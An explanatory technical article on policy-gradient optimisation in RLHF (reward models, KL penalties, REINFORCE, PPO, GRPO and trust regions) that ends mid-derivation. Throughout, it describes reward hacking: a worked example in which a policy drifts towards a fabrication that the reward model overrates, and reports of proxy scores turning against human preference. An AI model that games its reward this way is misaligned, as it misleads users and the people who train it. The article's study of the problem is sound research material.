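# Policy-gradient and natural-gradient optimisation of language models against learned reward models

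## Policies, learned reward models and the training objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgements of quality that are hard to write down as rules. People compare the model's responses, a second network (the reward model) learns from their choices to give any response a single score, and an optimiser then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The usual optimisers follow the policy gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises the expected score fastest, which they estimate from sampled responses. The natural gradient is a variant that measures the size of a change by its effect on the model's output probabilities instead of by the distance the weights move. Because the score is an imperfect measure of what people want, how the optimiser changes the model, and by how much, affects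 how much of the gain in score comes from the reward model's errors.

The method in this form comes from three OpenAI papers, which built on earlier work with Atari games and simulated robots. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained GPT-2 to continue text in a chosen style and to summarise. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models whose summaries of Reddit posts people preferred to the posters' own. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to open-ended requests from OpenAI's customers and produced the InstructGPT models, the forerunners of ChatGPT.

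### A language model as a policy

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for a response of $T$ tokens and $\theta$ for the model's weights. The probability of the whole response is then the product

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

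If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.36. This product shrinks quickly with length, so implementations use its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that maps each situation to a probability distribution over actions. If the prompt is the situation and the whole response is the action, a language model is already a policy before any reinforcement learning starts, because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists how this case differs from classical reinforcement learning. Prompts come from a dataset, and the response to one does not determine the next. The model receives one reward for the complete response, so a reply with a sound first half and a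 false conclusion gets a single score. Training also begins from a capable model, whereas the classical learner starts at random, so optimisation can damage abilities the model already has.

### Fitting the reward model

Ziegler and colleagues found early on that people had trouble giving consistent absolute grades, and so they asked for choices. The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It takes the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ to be

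$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The difference between two responses' scores is therefore the log odds that the first is preferred to the second. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

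The scoring function $r_\phi$ is itself a language model, with a layer on top that turns its final internal state into one number. Training adjusts its weights $\phi$ to minimise

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one the labeller rejected. A pair in which the chosen response leads by 3 contributes a loss of 0.05; if it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31, and the next update pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses at a time, and nine ranked responses yield 36 pairs. These pairs are so strongly correlated that shuffling them into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass. The team kept all the pairs from one prompt together in a batch instead.

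The reward model's loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a given prompt therefore changes no predicted preference. The absolute level of a score means nothing until someone fixes it by convention, as Ouyang and colleagues did by shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The choice of level is mostly harmless when training the policy, since a constant added to the scores of all responses to a prompt favours none of them.

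Comparisons can also leave scores undetermined in more serious ways. For a fixed list of items, classical results guarantee unique scores, up to that constant, provided the comparisons link all the items to one another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that these theorems do not carry over directly to a single network that must score every prompt and response. A looser form of the linking requirement still applies. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two responses have meaningfully comparable scores only if similar training comparisons connect them. If labellers never compare a certain kind of response with an ordinary one, the difference between the two responses' scores depends on how the network extrapolates.

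A labeller's choice may depend on more than the difference in reward between two responses. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log odds of a choice as that difference multiplied by the labeller's attention to it, plus a default leaning. For any assignment of rewards, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. Even with the defaults set to zero, the choices fix only the order of the responses, because attention can account for the size of every difference. This is a worst case, because it lets attention and defaults vary freely from pair to pair, and real labellers are presumably more regular. But it shows that more comparisons of the same sort, or a larger reward model, will not necessarily recover the reward people would endorse on reflection.

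Reward models do fairly well on data similar to their training data. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they had trained on. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Even on such data, reward models make systematic errors. When people improved a summary with an edit that also shortened it, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

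Those figures describe responses much like the training data, and training the policy moves it away from them. The loss constrains scores only on the pairs in the dataset, most of which come from the model before reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues warned that a policy very different from its starting point would produce a large distribution shift for the reward model. Optimisation makes this worse than an ordinary failure to generalise, because it makes high-scoring responses more likely. The policy therefore learns to produce bad responses that the reward model overrates, whereas underrating a good response loses only that response. Stiennon and colleagues found that under heavy enough optimisation their reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference.

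One remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's own responses. Ziegler and colleagues did this, retraining the reward model 19 times during a run. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy to one trained on a fixed dataset 71% of the time, but for the simpler style tasks the new comparisons made no difference. Labelling throughout a run is slow and expensive, so the more common safeguard is to limit how far the policy drifts.

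### KL divergence and the objective

The measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy that is usually its starting point. For one prompt it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, yes and no. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 for yes and 0.1 for no. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats, the nat being the unit when natural logarithms are used. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, and swapping the distributions in this example gives 0.511 nats. In the order used here, each log ratio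 is weighted by the policy's own probability, so a policy is penalised much more for often giving a response that the reference model almost never gave than for no longer giving a common one.

Training then maximises the expected score minus a charge for drift:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

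The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. Stiennon and colleagues subtract β ln(π<sub>θ</sub>/π<sub>ref</sub>) from the score of each sampled response, which equals the KL penalty on average. They use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to preserve coherence and topic in their style tasks, where labellers judged only the style. The scale of the scores affects this trade-off, but their level does not. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without knowing the spread of the reward model's scores.

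*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) avoids this optimisation stage by fitting the policy directly to the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training.

### Proxy rewards, learned and otherwise

Training should maximise the true reward, the quality that people care about, but it maximises a proxy reward instead. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) uses "proxy reward" for any score that stands in for the true reward, whether or not a network learned it from preferences.

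On mathematics problems, a short program can compute the reward by checking whether the final answer matches the known one. Such rewards are also proxies, since they commonly include a term for putting the answer in the required format. But they are not fitted to samples from an earlier policy, so they do not become less accurate as the policy moves away from those samples. Ackermann and colleagues note that several developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks of this kind, but warn that doing so with a learned reward model invites reward hacking. Experiments on checkable answers involve no learned reward model, so applying their results to training with one requires a separate argument.

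When no program can check an answer, developers may instead prompt a language model to judge it, giving the model the criteria and, if there is one, the correct answer. The judge needs no preference data of its own, but the policy can learn to write poor answers that the judge scores highly. According to Lambert, judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on benchmarks that test how well a scorer predicts preferences.

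Learned rewards no longer dominate post-training as they did in 2022. Lambert describes preference training as one of several components, alongside imitation of example responses and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Most of the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, the best-documented reasoning model of 2025, used checkable problems. Its last stage mixed these with general requests scored by preference reward models. Several developers' recipes from 2026 train specialist models with supervised and reinforcement learning, then distil them into one model. The companies behind the most capable models do not publish full recipes, so it is not publicly known how much of their training still uses learned rewards.

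### An example with three responses

To illustrate these quantities, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A is a harmless but useless reply, B is a good answer, and C is a polished fabrication that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | −2 |

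The reward model is right about A and B, but it predicts that people will prefer C to B 88% of the time, whereas labellers who followed the true reward would choose B 95% of the time. This error could easily go uncorrected during data collection, because if labellers rank nine responses sampled from the reference model, there is only about a 9% chance that C is among them. Checking average scores would not reveal much either, because the expected rewards under the reference model are close, at 0.32 for the proxy and 0.27 for the true reward.

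We can compare the reference model with two other policies, one that has shifted some probability from A to B and one that always answers with C.

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | KL (nats) | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| More B | 0.40, 0.59, 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
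| Always C | 0, 0, 1 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 4.61 | −1.61 | 0.70 |

The ranking of these three policies depends on β. At β = 1, the KL penalty for always choosing C, 4.61 nats, is larger than the reward gained by fabricating, and the policy with more B has the highest value. At β = 0.5, the policy that always fabricates has the highest value. None of the three is the best possible policy under the objective, for which there is an exact formula.

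## How the policy gradient turns reward scores into weight updates

A small change in the policy's weights changes the probability of a sampled response, not its text, because the response is a string of discrete tokens. The optimiser therefore cannot differentiate the reward model's score through the text, as it could if the output were continuous. The policy gradient instead differentiates the probabilities of responses and treats each score as a constant.

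### The REINFORCE estimate

Take a single prompt $x$ and leave the KL penalty aside. The expected proxy reward is a sum over all possible responses:

$$V(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y).$$

Only the probabilities depend on the weights. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \ln \pi$, the gradient is

$$\nabla V = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

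The last form is an average over responses drawn from the policy, so a program can estimate it without listing every possible response. The program samples a few responses, multiplies each score by the gradient of that response's log-probability, and averages the products. Ronald Williams published this estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. A step along $\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes $y$ more likely. The score scales the step, and a negative score reverses its direction.

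In the three-response example, A is the useless reply, B the good answer and C the fabrication that the reward model overrates. Suppose the policy stores one adjustable number, a logit, for each response. It turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. The gradient with respect to the logit $z_i$ of response $i$ is then

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

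where $\bar r$ is the expected score, 0.32 at the reference model. The three components are

- A: 0.70 × (0 − 0.32) = −0.224
- B: 0.29 × (1 − 0.32) = 0.197
- C: 0.01 × (3 − 0.32) = 0.027

C's score exceeds the average by almost four times as much as B's does, yet the gradient for C's logit is only about a seventh as large as for B's. The factor $\pi_i$ causes this, because a response that the policy almost never samples contributes almost nothing to the average. The natural gradient removes this factor. The KL penalty doesn't affect the update yet, because the divergence is at its minimum at the reference model and so its gradient there is zero for any β. A step of size 1 along the gradient moves the probabilities to 0.606, 0.383 and 0.011 and raises the expected true reward from 0.27 to 0.36.

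This only delays the problem. Once the policy has reached 2% A, 97% B and 1% C, the expected score equals B's score of 1. The gradient is then (−0.02, 0, 0.02), so only C's logit increases. Starting from 99% B and 1% C, with no KL penalty and steps of the same size, C passes 50% after 29 steps. In a real language model, responses share weights instead of having separate logits, so an update that favours B may also raise the probability of a C that resembles it.

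### Baselines

The estimate remains correct on average if we subtract any number $b$ from the scores, provided $b$ does not depend on the response sampled. The subtraction changes the expected gradient by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The number $b$ is the baseline, and the score minus the baseline is an estimate of the advantage.

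A good baseline reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. With one sampled response in the example, the variance summed over the three logits is 0.34 without a baseline and 0.17 with the expected score as the baseline. The difference is far larger when the scores include an arbitrary offset. Adding 10 to all three scores leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but the variance without a baseline rises to 49.6. Each update then strongly raises the probability of whichever response was sampled, and the relative preference for better responses emerges only after a great many samples. A baseline of 0.79 would reduce the variance in the original example further, to 0.07, but the expected score is easy to estimate, and the common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate it.

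### Credit for single tokens

Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of every token by the same advantage. If a 300-token answer gets a low score because of one wrong date, the update lowers the probability of all 300 tokens. Over many samples, the other tokens also appear in high-scoring answers, so their probabilities recover, while that of the wrong date does not. Assigning credit to the whole response is therefore correct on average, but it needs many samples. Lambert points out that supervised fine-tuning instead updates the model token by token towards a given text.

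The alternative is to treat each token as a separate action. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this in standard reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. The value of a state is the total reward the policy can expect from there on. The advantage of a token is the expected total after choosing it minus the value of the state before it.

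Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, estimates these values with a second network trained alongside the policy. It usually combines them by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015. For each token, the program first computes how much the predicted total changed:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\, \delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

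Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, which is zero before the last token if we ignore the KL penalty, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. (The general formula also discounts later rewards, which this version leaves out.)

Suppose a response has three tokens and a final score of 2. The value network predicts 0.5 from the prompt alone, 1.5 after the first token and 1.0 after the second. The changes from each value to the next, ending with the final score, are +1.0, −0.5 and +1.0.

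| λ | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 1.43 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

At λ = 1, each token's advantage is the final score minus the value network's prediction just before that token. The network serves only as a baseline, so its errors add no bias. At λ = 0, the second token gets a negative advantage only because the network lowered its prediction after reading it. This lets the optimiser locate the fault in the response from a single sample if the prediction is right, but biases the update if it is wrong. Intermediate values of λ trade variance against bias.

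Zhu and colleagues describe a version of PPO that subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before estimating the advantages, so the value network learns to predict the score minus the remaining penalties. With or without this subtraction, the network learns from the reward model's scores. If a certain opening tends to lead to responses that the reward model overrates, the value network will assign that opening a high value.

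PPO also uses clipping to limit how much one batch of samples can change the policy. Its main computational burden is the value network, which is often as large as the policy. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) say practitioners prefer methods without a value network because of this burden.

### Comparing the responses in a group

Such methods sample several responses to the same prompt and use their scores as the baseline. Leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO) compares each response with the mean score of the others:

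$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j,$$

where $G$ is the number of responses in the group. The baseline does not depend on response $i$, so the estimate is unbiased. Kool, van Hoof and Welling proposed the method in 2019, and Ahmadian and colleagues applied it to RLHF in 2024.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to avoid the memory and compute that PPO's value network requires. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which keeps the subtraction but drops this division and a second division by the length of the response.

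*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that including a response's own score in the group mean only rescales the leave-one-out advantages, although it appears to violate the condition on baselines. In a group of four, each Dr. GRPO advantage is exactly three quarters of the RLOO advantage, a difference that a slightly higher learning rate would offset.

Two groups of four show how much the division matters. The first contains two copies of A, one B and one C from the example, with scores 0, 0, 1 and 3. The second has scores 2.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 2.01.

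| Group | Score | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (mean 1, standard deviation 1.22) | 0 | −1.33 | −1 | −0.82 |
| | 0 | −1.33 | −1 | −0.82 |
| | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 3 | 2.67 | 2 | 1.63 |
| Second (mean 2.005, standard deviation 0.005) | 2.00 | −0.0067 | −0.005 | −1 |
| | 2.01 | 0.0067 | 0.005 | 1 |
| | 2.00 | −0.0067 | −0.005 | −1 |
| | 2.01 | 0.0067 | 0.005 | 1 |

In the first group, all three methods give the good answer B an advantage of zero because its score equals the group mean, and only the fabrication, C, gets a positive push. The expected push towards C is small because only about 4% of groups of four from the reference model contain it. In most batches C gets no direct push, but occasionally it gets a large one.

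### Dividing by the standard deviation

In the second group the reward model's scores differ by 0.01. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this lead means that people would choose the higher-scoring response 50.25% of the time. A reward model trained on a slightly different sample of comparisons could easily reverse the order. RLOO and Dr. GRPO give these responses advantages below 0.01 in size, whereas GRPO gives them advantages of plus and minus 1, more than half the size of the advantage it gives C for a lead of two points over the next-best response. (The table divides by $G$ in computing the variance. Programs that divide by $G - 1$ get plus and minus 0.87.)

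Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the overall scale of the score differences, whatever the group's size. According to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), the squared advantages in a normalised group of $G$ responses add up to $G - 1$ whenever the scores differ, however slightly. If seven of eight responses score the same and the eighth scores slightly higher, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two responses, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores.

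For a single prompt, dividing by the standard deviation would be nearly harmless. *SocialRL* (2026) shows that as the group size $G$ grows, the GRPO estimate approaches the true policy gradient divided by the standard deviation, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/G$. The division therefore changes the gradient's length but not its direction. But a batch contains many prompts with different standard deviations, so the division gives more weight to prompts whose responses the reward model scores almost equally. The gradients for these prompts are also the noisiest. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error of the normalised estimate that is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards.

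The usual argument for normalising, given in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), is that it evens out the size of advantages across prompts, which lowers the variance of the gradient and steadies training. When pass-or-fail rewards come from a checker rather than a learned reward model, normalising also gives hard problems more relative weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO* shows that the update for a prompt is then proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards under GRPO and to the square of that standard deviation under Dr. GRPO. In a group of eight, GRPO therefore gives a problem solved once 66% of the weight of one solved four times, while Dr. GRPO gives it 44%.

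That argument does not carry over well to learned rewards. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* calculates that the standard deviation of eight pass/fail rewards lies between 0.354 and 0.535 if the group has at least one pass and one failure. Normalisation can therefore change the relative weight of two such prompts by a factor of at most 1.51. Learned scores are continuous and can lie arbitrarily close together, so the factor has no upper limit. For the two groups in the table, it is about 245.

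Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested the effect of dividing by the standard deviation when scores come from a learned reward model. They model each score as the response's true utility plus noise, and conclude that the division helps when true differences dominate and harms when the scores are noisy and close together. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, with eight responses to each, scored by the reward model Athene-RM-8B. Removing the division raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the win rate on ArenaHard's creative-writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%, although the error ranges for the ArenaHard result overlap slightly. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with a checker. These are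 single training runs, and GPT-4o judged the responses instead of people, but the pattern fits the noise argument.

The same mechanism can do more damage when one part of the reward is constant. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied agents on long tasks where success is rare and the reward comes mostly from task success, not from a preference model. When every attempt in a group fails, a tiny supplementary reward supplies all the variation, and dividing by the group's standard deviation inflates it to full size. Knowing whether a run used this division was enough to tell whether it was catastrophic or benign. A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which fixes the overall scale but keeps advantages small in a nearly tied group.

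### Dividing by length

GRPO also divides each response's loss by its number of tokens. A response with an advantage of −1 then contributes −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens and −0.001 if it has 1,000. Liu and colleagues point out that this favours shorter correct answers and longer incorrect ones. When they trained on mathematics with rule-based checkers, Dr. GRPO stopped incorrect answers from growing ever longer. They also found the same division in several popular implementations of PPO that predate GRPO.

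*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this explanation, again using answers that are either right or wrong. A fine-tuning method that learned from both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than the same method restricted to correct ones. With a learned reward model, this discount applies to responses that score below the group's average. If the reward model also tends to underrate shorter text, as Stiennon and colleagues' model did, both biases would favour longer outputs.

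### When scores barely vary

Without normalisation, a prompt whose responses all score alike contributes almost nothing to the update. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, turned this into a theorem. For any prompt, the length of the expected gradient satisfies

$$\|\nabla V(\theta)\| \le 6\, L\, \gamma\; \mathrm{SD}(r)^{2/3},$$

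where $L$ is the length of the output in tokens, γ measures how strongly the model's logits respond to its weights, and SD(r) is the standard deviation of the rewards under the policy. Cutting the standard deviation by a factor of 1,000 lowers the limit by a factor of 100.

The gradient with a baseline, $\mathbb{E}[(r - V)\nabla \ln \pi]$, shows why. If all the likely responses score close to the average, $r - V$ is close to zero for each of them, and the unlikely responses carry little weight. The bound does not depend on the average score, so a prompt the policy always answers badly yields as small a gradient as one it always answers well. The same bound holds for PPO at the start of each round of updates. Adam, the usual optimiser, does not remove the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and prompts whose likely responses all score about the same still contribute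 the same negligible share.

Razin and colleagues looked for the effect by training GPT-2 and T5-base with PPO on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts had almost no variation in reward although their average reward was poor. On two of these, NarrativeQA and ToTTo, the change in a prompt's average reward during reinforcement learning correlated with the initial standard deviation of its reward at 0.48 and 0.46. Under supervised fine-tuning on the same data, the correlations were 0.05 and 0.16.

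Too little sampling could also explain slow learning on such prompts, since the policy may never produce a good response. To rule this out, the team built classification tasks with few enough outputs to compute the gradient exactly. They first trained networks to spread their probability over several labels per input, then rewarded a single label. For some inputs that label was not among the original ones, so nearly all the probability lay on equally bad outputs. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on these inputs in a reasonable time, whereas supervised fine-tuning did so quickly.

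On NarrativeQA, plain reinforcement learning reached an average training reward of 0.10. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for varied output did not improve on this, but supervised fine-tuning beforehand raised the reward to 0.54. Fine-tuning for 40% of the usual steps on 1% of the labelled examples was enough for later reinforcement learning to achieve 96% of the reward it reached after the full phase. These experiments used small models, and none of the rewards came from human feedback.

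### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extended the analysis to RLHF. Benchmarks usually grade a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. The gradient, however, depends on how far apart the scores are, and a reward model can rank every pair correctly while giving all the likely responses nearly the same score. The paper proves that the training time needed to raise either the expected proxy reward or the expected true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over prompts. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

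Suppose a second reward model gives A, B and C in the three-response example scores of 0, 0.1 and −2. Unlike the original model, it ranks all three correctly. But most of its score range separates C from the other two, and the policy hardly ever produces C, so its reward variance at the reference model is 0.04, compared with 0.28 for the original. At the first step, the expected true reward rises about twelve times as fast under the flawed original model as under the accurate second one. The original model's lead would not last, because it goes on to reward C.

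To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, using ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the gold reward model. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. A sixth proxy ranked responses in the same order as the gold model but gave them scores that were closer together. They put all the rewards on the same scale so that differences in variance would not merely reflect different units.

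| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

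The squeezed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and 0.83 with the gain in gold reward. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with both gains, but the average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor of the gain in gold reward, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy may not hold in general.

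High variance also improves only the speed of training. In longer runs, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. The more accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence from the initial policy.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises their variance, but it enlarges the noise in the sampled gradient by the same factor as the signal, and it did not change the results in preliminary experiments. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does much the same thing separately for each prompt. Razin and colleagues suggest sampling more responses per prompt or training reward models to leave larger margins between good and bad responses, but they tested neither.

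They also paired several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The least accurate of the four on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, produced the highest variance for every policy. It also produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but these gains did not lead to higher gold reward.

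## Limiting each update: importance ratios, clipping and learning rate

The policy-gradient estimate requires responses sampled from the current policy. After a large change in the weights, the old batch no longer represents what the policy would produce. But sampling is slow, because the model generates responses token by token, so practical systems take several optimisation steps on each batch. They therefore need a way to reuse old samples and a limit on how much to rely on them.

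### Reusing samples with importance ratios

The importance ratio is the probability of a response under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Weighting each old sample by its ratio gives the right average for the new policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[A(y)] = \sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\, A(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\rho(y)\, A(y)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}.$$

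In the three-response example, we can use samples from the reference model to estimate the average score of the policy that has shifted probability from the useless reply A to the good answer B. The ratio is 0.59/0.29 = 2.03 for B and 1 for the fabrication C. The weighted average score is 0.29 × 2.03 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 × 3 = 0.62, the correct value.

The method becomes unreliable when the policies are far apart. For the policy that always answers C, the ratio is 100 for C and 0 for the other answers. A batch of four without C then gives an estimate of 0, and a batch with one C gives 75, while the true value is 3. The estimate is right on average, but in any one batch it is too far from the true value to be useful.

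Long responses make this worse, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 300 tokens becomes 2% more likely, the product is about 380. PPO avoids such products by giving each token its own ratio $\rho_t$, which leads to the surrogate objective

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t \rho_t\, \hat A_t\Big].$$

A token's ratio corrects for the change in that token's probability given the text before it, but not for the change in the probability of reaching that text. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) explains that, despite this omission, the surrogate has the same gradient as the true expected reward at the old weights. A small enough step that improves the surrogate therefore also improves the expected reward, but the matching gradients don't determine how large that step can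 be.

Suppose a batch contains A twice, B once and C once, with advantages of −1, −1, 0 and 2. Each response is a single token, and we maximise the surrogate by gradient ascent with a step size of 1. The first step raises the probability of C from 1% to 2.3%. The ratio for C is now 2.26, which multiplies its weight in the next step. After three steps, C has a probability above 99%, even though it is a fabrication that was sampled only once, by chance.

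### TRPO's constraint

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the method of Schulman and colleagues, maximises the surrogate subject to a hard limit:

$$\max_\theta\; L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s))\big] \le \delta.$$

The limit δ applies to the KL divergence from the policy that sampled the current batch, and it resets with every batch. The KL penalty in the training objective instead measures divergence from the frozen reference model.

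The theory behind TRPO supports a penalty rather than a constraint. The true expected reward is at least the surrogate minus a constant times the largest KL divergence in any state, so maximising that difference can never make the policy worse. But with a discount factor of 0.99 and advantages no larger than 1, the constant is 39,600, so the penalty for a divergence of just 0.0001 nats is about 4 units of reward. Schulman and colleagues switched to a constraint on the average divergence because the penalty allowed only tiny steps. Solving the constrained problem requires second-order information about the policy, which TRPO handles with conjugate gradients.

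Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version for language models, where there is no discounting and a response has at most $T$ tokens. They measure change by total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. If $D$ is the largest total variation at any token and ξ the largest absolute reward, then

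$$J(\pi_\theta) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ge L' - 2\,\xi\, T(T-1)\, D^2,$$

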